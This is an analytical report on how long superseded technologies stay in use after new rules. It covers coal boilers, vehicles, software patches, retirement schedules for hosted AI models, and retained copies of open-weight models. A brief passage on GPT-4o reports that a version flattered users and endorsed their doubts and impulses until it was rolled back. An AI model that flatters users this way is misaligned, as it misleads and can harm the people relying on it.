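Existing coal boilers were exempt from the rules for new ones. Lawmakers expected them to close after about 30 years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018. According to court documents, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly by the late 1980s that they were often or always out of service. Duke rebuilt parts of their boilers instead of scrapping them, at several times the original cost of the generating units.

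Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, taking account of age, size and other sulphur rules. Because New Source Review began applying to boilers of different sizes and uses at different times, they could partly separate the effect of the exemption from that of age. They found that an exempt boiler was 1.5 percentage points more likely to stay in use each year. If, for example, regulated boilers retired at 2.5% a year and exempt ones at 1%, 60% of the regulated boilers would remain after 20 years, compared with 82% of the exempt ones.

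Exempt boilers also ran for about 790 more hours a year, because a scrubber makes each unit of electricity more expensive to produce. An earlier study by Stanton also found that utilities used regulated plants less than exempt ones. The exemption therefore increased both the number of old boilers still in use and the exposure from them.

In 1998, the boilers that predated the programme emitted 5.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide, not counting those owned by cooperatives and some others. Bialek and colleagues estimate that without the exemption they would have emitted 1.6 million tons less, and they value the damage from the extra emissions at $65 billion in 2000 dollars. This rough calculation compares the actual programme with one that covered every boiler, so it includes the pollution that exempt boilers emitted simply because they had no scrubbers. It doesn't show that emissions were higher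 than they would have been with no programme at all.

Older studies disagree about whether strict rules for new power plants harm the environment by keeping old ones in use. Maloney and Brady concluded in 1988 that regulation had delayed retirements and harmed the environment. In 1993, Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that regulation had raised the average age of power plants by more than 22%, but they mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins suggests this is because coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so a newer one may not have been much cleaner. In other industries, Becker and Henderson found that exemptions helped old chemical plants survive, while Levinson found no significant effect on the age of printing and paint factories.

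The effect on retirement also appears outside the United States. Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues (2020), in *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, studied coal-fired generating units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. According to Bialek and colleagues' summary, plants retired at significantly older ages where the rules for new and existing plants differed more. Countries with larger differences in these rules may also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the boiler-by-boiler study.

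### Why exempt old systems at all?

Building safety into a new system often costs less than adding it later. A designer can leave room for a scrubber, but the owner of an old plant may have to rebuild parts of it to fit one. As with nuclear plants, an upgrade is harder to justify if the plant will soon close. Owners can also argue that it is unfair to change the rules after they have invested. If governments often changed rules this way, investors might demand higher returns or build fewer new systems, including some that would have been safer than the ones they replaced.

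A rule that covers old systems as well as new ones may never pass. Californian car owners defeated a proposal for compulsory emission retrofits in the 1960s. People who will buy new cars in the future don't yet know it and rarely organise, so legislators find it easier to put the cost on them. Existing firms may support strict rules for new plants, because these rules make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

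An exemption for existing systems can be worth accepting if the only politically possible alternative is no rule. In Gruenspecht's projections, the car standards increased some emissions for about four years and then reduced them. Exemptions for power plants are harder to justify because the initial period of higher emissions can last for decades. The fairness argument for an exemption also weakens with time, since an owner who expected to run a boiler for 30 years has little claim to an exemption in its fiftieth year.

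### When is the effect small?

Strict rules do little to keep old systems in use longer when compliance is cheap. A feature that adds $200 to a $40,000 car raises its price by only 0.5%, which will hardly deter buyers who value the feature. The effect is also small when an old system is a poor substitute for a new one. In Jacobsen and van Benthem's simulation, making buyers half as willing to switch between cars of different ages reduced the loss of fuel savings from 12.5% to 6.6%.

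Delayed replacement is a greater risk with a boiler than with a machine that wears out in five years whatever its owner does, because owners can postpone replacing long-lived systems for longer. The risk is also greater if old systems become more dangerous with age. But a delay does little harm if, without the standard, new systems would be no safer than old ones.

Other rules and competing technologies also affect how long old systems stay in use. Bialek and colleagues found that exemptions did less to keep old boilers running in states with strict sulphur rules of their own. An exemption also can't protect an old system from a cheaper competing technology. *Abate or Exit?*, a study of mercury rules, notes that American coal-fired generation fell by more than half between 2001 and 2019, when shale gas became a cheap alternative.

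### Expiry dates, payments and charges

An exemption can end on a fixed date. If Congress had written its 30-year expectation into law in 1977, every exempt boiler would have had to meet the new limits or close by 2007. A deadline makes owners give up the remaining value of working systems or pay for a retrofit, but the tanker and tank car deadlines show that this approach can work.

New Source Review ended an existing plant's exemption from the rules for new plants when the owner made a major modification that increased emissions, which gave owners a reason to avoid improvements. A more efficient boiler is cheaper to run, so its owner may run it more, and that can count as an increase in emissions even if dirtier plants elsewhere run less. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, by Bushnell and Wolfram, finds that stricter enforcement of the modification rule reduced capital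 spending at exempt plants but had no discernible effect on emissions. But Keohane and colleagues found that plants reduced their emissions when they were likely to become targets of enforcement.

Scrappage payments counteract the Gruenspecht effect by making it more attractive to scrap an old system than to repair it. Gruenspecht calculated that a $250 payment for scrapping a 15-year-old car would lead to lower emissions than the 1981 standards. However, owners who were about to scrap their cars anyway can also claim the money.

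Jacobsen and van Benthem put the average value of a 15-year-old car at $2,668 in 2009 dollars. If a $500 payment for scrapping a car this old has the same effect as a $500 fall in its value, then on their figures owners will scrap about 12 of every 100 such cars in a year instead of ten. The government pays for all 12, including the ten they would have scrapped anyway, so each additional car scrapped costs it roughly $3,700.

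The 2009 American scheme known as cash for clunkers paid $3,500 or $4,500 to people who traded in an old vehicle for a more economical new one. Mian and Sufi found that it changed the timing of new car purchases without increasing their total number. Jacobsen and van Benthem add that people who buy new cars may be very different from the last owners of old ones, who often do their own repairs. A scheme that requires a new purchase can therefore miss the vehicles that would stay in use longest.

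A charge on harm applies to old and new systems alike, so it doesn't give old systems an advantage. The American sulphur dioxide market, which Congress created in 1990, required power plants to hold a permit for each ton they emitted. Many boilers exempt from New Source Review then switched to low-sulphur coal or installed scrubbers. The government gave existing plants free permits, and owners kept receiving them even after a plant closed, so they didn't have to keep an old boiler running to be compensated.

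Charges can also achieve the same reduction more cheaply, because they encourage owners to make the cheapest improvements first. Swift estimated that New Source Review required some efficient new gas turbines to remove pollution at a cost of more than $25,000 a ton, at least 25 times the cost of reductions available at existing sources. Stavins also cites estimates that fuel-economy standards cost society 41 to 63 cents per gallon saved, compared with 8 cents for a small gasoline tax. He warns against making too much of this comparison, because the standards required much larger savings, and each additional gallon costs more to save than the last.

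But a regulator has to measure harm to charge for it. This is easier for power plants, which have a limited number of chimneys to monitor, than for vehicles. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, a study of vehicle pollution, notes that roadside sensors are inaccurate for individual cars and that drivers may find ways around scheduled tests if a lot of money depends on the result. The risk of rare accidents is even harder to charge for, because most dangerous systems cause no measurable harm in a given year. An expiry date is easier to enforce for those systems than a charge.

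### The rush before a deadline

Buyers who know that a standard is coming can buy before it takes effect. If 10% of a year's purchases move from just after the deadline to just before it, they add about as much avoidable harm as postponing the standard by a tenth of a year. Some of these buyers will also retire an older system a few months early, but that benefit lasts only months, while the new system may lack the safety improvement for its whole life.

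American truck operators faced tighter emission limits from model year 2007. Sales of the heaviest trucks reached about 284,000 in 2006, then fell to about 151,000 in 2007. If buyers would otherwise have spread these purchases evenly over the two years, they brought forward about 66,000, or 31% of a normal year's sales. That would be equivalent to delaying the limits by almost four months. The true figure is probably lower, because sales fell again in 2008 as the economy weakened.

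The rush to beat a deadline can have a longer effect if the rule depends on when construction starts. Factory capacity limits how many trucks buyers can register before a deadline, but a shipowner may only need a yard to lay the keel, the first part of the hull. Stricter limits on nitrogen oxides applied to ships with keels laid from January 2016, so owners had yards lay keels before then for ships that entered service years later.

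Regulators can reduce the rush by setting the cut-off before buyers have time to react. Under the Clean Air Act, federal performance standards for new plants generally cover any plant whose construction starts after the government proposes the standard. Builders do not know exactly what they will have to meet until the standard is final, but they cannot avoid it by starting work soon after the proposal.

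## How quickly are older versions of software and hosted AI models replaced?

Software doesn't wear out, and another copy costs almost nothing to make. How long an old version stays in use therefore depends mostly on who controls the running copy. A company that runs a program on its own computers can update it for every user in a day, but when owners have to install the new version themselves, some never do.

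### Software that owners update themselves

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software of many websites that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. A fix was available the same day. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) used repeated scans of the web to estimate that 24 to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. The share was 11% two days later and still about 3% almost two months later.

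The lag to 50% was therefore under two days, but the lag to 95% was more than two months. Operators of the busiest sites acted first, and none of the top 100 was still vulnerable after two days, so the risk per visit probably fell faster than the number of vulnerable sites. The researchers also emailed some of the slower operators, which raised the rate of patching by 47%.

Less famous flaws take longer to fix. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and that about 8% were still open after a year.

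Some owners can't update without buying new hardware. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, four years after releasing its successor. Around that time, StatCounter estimated from website visits that about 40% of Windows desktop computers still ran Windows 10. Windows 11 doesn't officially support most processors made before about 2018, so many of these owners would have needed a new computer. Microsoft offered at least another year of security updates to people who enrolled. Old hardware is a bigger problem in hospitals. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical devices often stay in use for 10 to 30 years, which can be much longer than the manufacturer supports their software.

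### Recalls by remote update

A car maker that can update its cars remotely can fix software faults without waiting for owners to visit a workshop. In October 2021, Tesla sent new driver-assistance software to customers who had volunteered to test it. A fault in that version could make a car brake for an obstacle that wasn't there. Tesla sent out a correction and formally recalled 11,704 cars. More than 99.8% of them had the correction by 29 October, six days after the faulty version went out.

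Workshop recalls are much slower and less complete than remote updates. Even for recent models, the repair rate in J.D. Power's figures was only 73%. Tesla's result is close to a best case, because the testers had connected cars and were used to installing updates. A remote update can't replace a physical part such as an airbag inflator.

### How a provider retires a hosted model

Users of a hosted AI model send requests to the provider's computers and never receive the model's weights. OpenAI offers its models mainly through the ChatGPT app, which is for the public, and an application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own programs to the models.

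OpenAI usually announces a model's retirement, removes it from ChatGPT and shuts it down in the API months later. Until the shutdown, OpenAI calls the model "deprecated", but it still works. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available API models and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal reasons. After shutdown, the standard API rejects requests for the model, though some customers may be able to keep using it by paying for dedicated capacity.

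The table combines dates from OpenAI's retirement notices, including *Deprecations*, its list of past and planned API shutdowns. The second column uses the date in the name of each model's first API version.

| Model | First version | Left ChatGPT | API shutdown | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 (last versions) | 11 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 11 months |
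| o4-mini | April 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 10 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 13 months |

On this schedule, the models spend between 16 and 32 months in the API. GPT-5.1 lasted about four months in ChatGPT but will last nearly 17 in the API. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that the newer GPT-5.5 will leave ChatGPT on 14 October 2026 but stay available to developers.

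Providers choose this delay for commercial reasons, to give customers time to change and test their programs. Suppose a safety standard takes effect and a provider immediately gives six months' notice for every legacy model. If people use those models as much as before until the last day, the avoidable harm is half a year's worth. The comparable figure for American cars, using the EPA's survival rates, was eight to nine years' worth. But a standard that covers only new models gives the provider no reason to issue that notice, so the legacy models could run for as long as they would have without the standard.

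### GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some subscribers had told the company that they needed more time to move their work to another model, or that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. If that is a share of all users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among paying subscribers, the only users who could select it.

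The last 0.1% of users still amounted to about 100,000 people, according to Fortune (2026), based on an estimated 100 million daily users. They may also have differed from other users in ways that affect risk. Critics had called a version of GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed too readily. Some people had become emotionally attached to it and objected to its successor's guardrails, which are designed to detect possible health concerns and discourage such relationships. The last 0.1% of users could therefore have accounted for much more than 0.1% of any harm from the model's flattery, but OpenAI's usage figure can't show whether they did.

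Users didn't have to install anything when GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Existing conversations continued on newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April. OpenAI also lets enterprise and education customers turn some older models back on for a limited period, as its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains.

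Developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer than ChatGPT users. OpenAI removed a chat version from the API on 17 February 2026, but other versions remained, as VentureBeat had said they would. OpenAI removed the original May 2024 version on 23 October. Two later versions were still available on 18 November, and OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027, which is 17 months after it first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

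The retirement date can also depend on which company runs the model. Microsoft scheduled the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to retire from its cloud service on 31 March 2026 for standard deployments and on 1 October for several other types. OpenAI was still offering that version through its own API in November.

OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that this is half the notice OpenAI promises for generally available models, and that the company gave no reason. The article warns that website plugins often save the model's name in their settings, so someone who set up a plugin in 2024 may not know they are still using GPT-4o mini until the plugin stops working.

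### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

OpenAI's largest shutdown went ahead on the planned date. The company had announced in April that it would remove GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and several other models, along with versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes). Four days after the shutdown, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off versions of GPT-4 and o1. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) confirms that OpenAI also shut down o3-mini and o4-mini on the planned date.

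The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had been available for 40 months when OpenAI removed it from the standard API. Its use there fell to zero that day, even among customers who had ignored every email about the change. The last few percent of old cars in a vehicle fleet never disappear this way, because no one can stop them all at once.

TecAdmin notes that OpenAI doesn't redirect requests for a retired model to a newer one, so a program that still requests the old model gets an error. But Google redirects requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Programs that use those two models keep working, but their answers, speed and cost may change before their developers have tested the newer models.

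### What happens to programs that use a retired model?

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how developers respond when a model they depend on is about to be shut down. Kim searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for commits (recorded code changes) that moved a program away from a retired model or service. The search covered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

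It found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of these to an official retirement, and 3,933 involved something that had already shut down. Two researchers checked 300 of the matched commits by hand and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. Others just updated a list of models or mentioned the old name, so Kim adjusted the main estimates to allow for this.

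About 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, with a margin of error of two or three percentage points. Of the commits made after a shutdown, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months, so the remaining 45% were more than three months late.

Moving late doesn't always mean that a program broke. According to the study's abstract, these migrations happened after the application had started failing, but the detailed results are less clear. Among genuine migrations after shutdown, the researchers classed 40% as repairs to a program in use and 45% as planned changes that didn't mention a failure. Another 14% only tidied up lists of models. If 82% of migrations came after shutdown and 40% of those were repairs, then about a third of all migrations were late repairs. This estimate is rough because the hand-checked sample had a different mix of providers from the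 full set.

The researchers also recorded whether each commit described something breaking, whatever the purpose of the change. Among migrations after shutdown, they found breakage in 63% of those involving Anthropic models, 29% for Google and 19% for OpenAI. About 8% of genuine migrations involved a silent failure, in which the program failed without an obvious error. For example, a program meant to identify dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was shut down.

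Most migrations needed little new code. The median commit added 14 lines, deleted six and changed two files. Programs that only sent text to a model needed a median of six added lines, compared with 63 for those that let the model use tools and 155 for those that looked up documents. Programs built on a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the developer couldn't transfer the earlier fine-tuning to the replacement. These line counts don't measure the time spent testing the new model's answers. In 94% of cases, developers had written the model's name directly into the source code instead of keeping it in a settings file.

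Developers who had more warning were more likely to migrate before shutdown. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and 89% of migrations from its models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, and only 13% of those migrations were late. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by just over 60%.

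That result depends heavily on the Assistants API. The late share differed little between four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice (59 to 97%) and four Anthropic retirements with about 60 days' notice (79 to 97%). Developers moving away from the Assistants API also had to rewrite part of their program, so they may have started planning earlier for that reason. Across all 13 retirements that Kim compared, the link between notice and lateness could be due to chance.

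Experience didn't seem to help developers move on time. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, developers moved late in 73% of cases both the first time and later on, though they made the later repairs sooner, after a median of 22 days instead of 45. Only about 8% of migrations switched to a different provider, so a provider whose retirements break customers' programs loses few customers.

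The study covers only public code, and only commits whose descriptions name the retired model, so it misses companies' private programs and projects that nobody repaired. It also counts a program as late if its developer stopped using the model in time but removed the name from the code afterwards. It counts code changes rather than requests to the model, so a student's abandoned chatbot can count as much as a service with a million users.

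A developer who misses a hosted model's shutdown date can no longer use the old model through that provider, whereas the owner of a recalled car can keep driving it unrepaired. A late migration therefore causes an outage instead of prolonging the old model's hazard. It can still affect risk indirectly, because providers have a reason to allow more time if a shutdown would break customers' programs. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the January shutdown came without the required notice, and in another, a user asks the company to keep GPT-4.1 until it has a genuine replacement. Longer notice prevents some outages but also lets people use the old model for longer.

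### When many companies host the same model

A developer can't retire a model this way if other companies also host it. Anyone may download an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the models they download. Customers use these like any other hosted model, but an old version stays available until every host stops offering it.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests that passed through AI Ping, a Chinese service, in the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 hosting companies AI Ping listed, 23 offered the older DeepSeek-V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek had already released V3.1 and V3.2, but V3 and R1 together still received 32% of requests among the 16 groups of models in the published comparison. V3.2 came second with about 25%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use after newer Qwen models appeared.

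The researchers suggest that developers keep an older model because they have already tested it and adjusted their instructions to suit it. That fits Kim's finding that most developers don't upgrade until they have to. But the figures cover only three months and one company's customers, and they aren't market shares. They also don't track the same customers over time, so they can't show how quickly people replace old versions. Li and colleagues also warn that hosts may change a model without changing its name, so two services that list the same model may not run exactly the same one.

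*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found both users staying with old models and rapid adoption of new ones. It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The data came from OpenRouter, a platform that connects users to over 300 models from more than 60 providers. Some groups of early users kept using a model far longer than later users did. The researchers think this happens when a model is the first to meet a particular need well, because users then have little reason to leave.

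But new open-weight models often gained substantial use within weeks. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models handled more than half of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, but a year later no model handled more than a quarter. As with vehicles, a falling share doesn't prove that people stopped using the older models, because total use of open-weight models was also growing.

OpenRouter's data also come from people who chose a service that makes switching easy, and who may therefore change models more readily than companies that connect to a single provider. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that the data exclude models that people run themselves, which are often small. Users control these copies completely and can keep running them for as long as they like.

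### New versions can bring new hazards

Fast replacement reduces risk only if the new version is safer. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. People had to repair many of them by hand, so the fix reached machines much more slowly than the faulty update had.

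A provider can usually correct a hosted model faster, because the faulty copy is on its own computers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 with a bug that made them worse at understanding images. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a fix three days later and advises customers to repeat their tests and retry any affected work. The bug also affected computer use, where a model operates software by looking at the screen, and a fix can't undo a wrong action the model has already taken.

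OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for the remaining versions of GPT-4o. A developer who switched on its release day would have moved from a familiar model to one with a fault nobody had yet announced. Waiting a week would have avoided the problem. Delay can therefore sometimes help an individual customer, even if it slows the fall in total risk.

Customers don't always have that choice. In the OpenAI API, the model name "chat-latest" always points to the current ChatGPT model. OpenAI changed that model in August and October 2026, and each time, programs using that name switched to the new model. A developer can avoid this by choosing a version with a fixed date in its name, but that version may stay in use until OpenAI shuts it down.

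Even a safety update that reaches nearly every user may not work. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them software meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Nearly all the cars received the update, but four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it was adequate, partly because updated cars had continued to crash. NHTSA also noted that owners had to turn on part of the remedy and could easily turn it off.

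Providers can limit the damage from a bad version by releasing each new version to a small share of users first. If 5% of users receive it for the first few days, a fault that appears in that time affects about a twentieth as many people as it would in a full release. The other 95% wait a few days longer for any safety improvement. This adds little to the total lag when old API versions take months to retire.

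The provider also needs to be able to reverse an update. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Three days later, the company started restoring the previous version, which it could do only because it had kept a copy.

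## How long do downloaded and stored model weights stay in use?

A provider can shut down a hosted model on a chosen day, but a downloaded model works for as long as someone keeps the file. How long it stays in use therefore depends on what its many owners do with their copies.

A retained copy is a copy of a model's weights that still exists after the developer has replaced, withdrawn or retired the model. It may sit unused on a disk, or be running and answering requests. The weights may also survive inside a product or in a derivative model, made by altering them. An unused copy adds nothing to exposure, but its owner can start running it within minutes.

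An owner may stop running a model years before deleting the file, and a derivative model can stay in use even after that file is deleted. Deleting the original from the website that published it removes only the website's copy, so people can keep using downloaded copies and derivative models.

Suppose 1,000 people have stored a model, and each has a 20% chance of deleting or losing it in any year. Half the copies are gone after about three years and 95% after about 13. But the expected number of copies stays above one for about 31 years, and whoever holds the last copy can put it back online for everyone. The time until 95% of copies are gone is therefore a poor guide to when a model stops being available, although the same measure is useful for cars.

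### Withdrawing a model after release

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer can't recall every copy of a model once people can download its weights. A platform such as Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, can remove its copy, which stops many casual users, but determined users can still find the model elsewhere or run a copy they saved. Fixes may not reach every copy either, because each user has to choose to install them.

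*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, noting that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights it has already published. One of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. If a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the framework relies on others, such as hosting platforms, to limit the harm.

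The AI company Runway had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, on Hugging Face, but the page disappeared in August 2024. AI safety specialists wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2024) that the removal was probably a response to their questions to companies about the use of such models to make child sexual abuse images.

By 7 September 2024, a copy of the withdrawn model was available on another Hugging Face page. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for the copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. The site normally counts downloads over the previous 30 days, and the figure can't be a running total because it fell. Some programs download a model each time they start, so there were probably far fewer users than downloads. Even so, many people or programs were still downloading the model 15 months after its withdrawal.

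Other copies were easy to find. When aki0327 reported on Hugging Face's forum that the original page was missing, another user replied with the address of the replacement. ZXC172 offers another copy, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, which was still online in July 2026. Its description warns that the model is several generations out of date.

The withdrawal did break programs that downloaded the weights from the old address. On the page of a model that depended on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others to switch to a different source. Developers only had to change the address, whereas they have to move to a different model when a provider shuts down a hosted one.

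A company can keep running a model after it has been withdrawn, then stop because few customers use it. DeepInfra, which runs models for customers, says in its notice *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* that it replaced the model because few people were using it. It now redirects requests to a newer image generator, but anyone can still download the old one and run it elsewhere.

Announcing a withdrawal in advance gives people time to make copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then organised an archiving effort on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

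A developer has more control before it publishes a model's weights. Tse and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, and describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They also suggest letting only approved users download some models. This works only if none of those users shares the weights. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

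If a model were encrypted so that it ran only on chips that had received a valid key, its developer could in principle recall it by no longer issuing keys. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of control on a model as large as today's most capable ones.

### How quickly do researchers move to newer models?

People can stop using a model while it is still available. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured how long scientists keep using a language model in their research. She examined 108,514 papers that cited one or more of 62 models. She then used an AI classifier on the text around each citation to identify 22,504 papers whose authors used a model to produce their results. Nearly all the models have open weights, so the results mostly describe models that researchers can download.

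For each model, Trišović fitted a curve to the number of papers using it each year. She defines a model's lifespan as the time during which use stays at or above half its peak. If a model peaks at 400 papers a year, its lifespan ends when use falls below 200, even if it is still used more than another model ever was. This measure doesn't show how many users remain after that point or how long they keep using the model.

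Model lifespans were 23% shorter with each later release year, which compounds to a fall of about 65% over four years. With model size held constant, models from 2023 had lifespans 3.8 years shorter than those from 2019. Together, these figures imply lifespans of roughly six years for a 2019 model and two years for a 2023 model. Release year predicted lifespan much better than model size or design did.

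Newer models also reached their peak sooner, as the next table shows.

| Release year | Models | Years of data | Age at peak use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 7 | 4.0 years |
| 2020 | 6 | 6 | 3.4 years |
| 2021 | 6 | 5 | 2.9 years |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 2.0 years |
| 2023 | 19 | 3 | 1.5 years |

The study may exaggerate this trend. Trišović can't calculate a lifespan for a model whose use is still rising, so she leaves it out. Suppose half of all models peak two years after release and half peak after five, whatever their release year. With data up to 2025, the average for models released in 2019 would include both kinds, but the average for 2023 would include only those that peaked after two years. The average time to peak would appear to fall from 3.5 years to two, even though the true average was still 3.5.

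This bias probably doesn't explain the whole result. Trišović classified only three models as still rising. When she limited the calculation to models with at least two years of data, time to peak fell by 27% per release year. With at least four years of data, it fell by 18%, so the trend weakened but didn't disappear.

Another problem is that Trišović used a parabola, which falls as steeply as it rises and so can't represent a long tail. The 2023 models also have only three yearly figures each, which a parabola would fit exactly whatever the figures were. She advises caution about those models and describes her lifespan estimates as lower bounds.

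The table also fits a different explanation. All five peaks fall between early 2023 and mid-2024 when each age at peak use is added to the release year. Scientists may have left many older models at about the same time, when much better ones arrived after ChatGPT. The older models would have had longer lifespans only because they came out earlier. In that case, the study describes one wave of replacement, and lifespans needn't keep shrinking by 23% a year.

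### How derivative models accumulate

People can keep making new versions of an old model after its developer has moved on. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, counted the fine-tuned models that users uploaded to Hugging Face after the release of each base model, the one they started from. They adapted a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers:

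c(t) = e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1

Here c is the number of fine-tuned models uploaded by month t, and Φ is a standard statistical curve that rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The parameter μ sets how soon most of the growth comes, and σ sets how gradual it is. The eventual total is e^λ − 1, which is about 19 fine-tuned models if λ is 3 and 147 if λ is 5.

The formula fitted most base models reasonably well. For a minority, including some with sudden jumps in popularity, the fit gave values of λ in the hundreds of thousands or more, which would imply an impossibly large number of derivatives. Some models attracted little interest at first and much more later, so low interest in the first few months doesn't show that a model has been forgotten.

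This count can never fall, because it includes every derivative uploaded since the base model's release. When the curve levels off, people have stopped adding derivatives, but they may still be using the existing ones. The count also doesn't measure how much people use each derivative, and it leaves out derivatives with unclear labels or names.

Bhandari and colleagues found that 80% of the fine-tuned models came from 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.3%. A safety measure that developers built into those base models before release could reach most of their derivatives, if it survived the fine-tuning. A flaw can spread the same way, and correcting the base model later doesn't correct the derivatives.

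Derivatives also complicate the calculation of the lag. A model uploaded in 2026 can be an altered version of weights from 2023, and it may still have their weaknesses. Counting it as a 2026 model would make the installed base look newer than it is. For inherited weaknesses, the risk formula should use the base model's production year.

### Old models on exposed servers

Nobody keeps a register of people who run downloaded models. Researchers can observe some of them through Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. When installed directly, Ollama accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. It has no built-in password protection, so anyone who finds an exposed server can list the models on it.

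SentinelLABS searched for these servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet, and reported the results in *Silent Brothers*. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. About 36% appeared only once. A fairly small group of long-running servers, the 13% that appeared more than 100 times, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 ranked first, second and third among model families whether the researchers counted observations, servers or days of operation, so the ranking doesn't depend on which of these measures is used. The agreement is weaker evidence that old models stay in use, because each family includes several models, and a family can keep its rank while users change versions.

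The number of models on each server is more informative. The average rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year, which suggests that some owners add new models without deleting old ones. Servers on home and telecom networks held more models than other servers but were less likely to be running one when the researchers checked, so many of their models were stored but not in use.

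In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for exposed servers almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 internet addresses. Half of these were visible on five days or fewer, and 4.4% on 180 days or more. A server can keep running after its address changes, so these figures understate how long some servers last.

Old models remained common throughout the year. Meta had replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, almost seven months before the scans began, but the standard version of Llama 3 still appeared 515,420 times in the daily scans, compared with 565,325 times for the most common version of Llama 3.1.

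Owners rarely updated the Ollama program either. Version 0.1.33, from 2024, was the most common over the whole year, at 6.5% of the versions recorded, and was still among the three most common in each of the last five months. An owner can update Ollama without changing the models, so the version mainly shows how well people maintain their servers.

Xu and colleagues also followed servers that lacked one of five security fixes. For each fix, at most 2.9% of these servers had installed it at the same address by the end of the study, while 30 to 65% had disappeared. The share of servers without one of the fixes fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mostly because new servers appeared with newer software and old ones disappeared.

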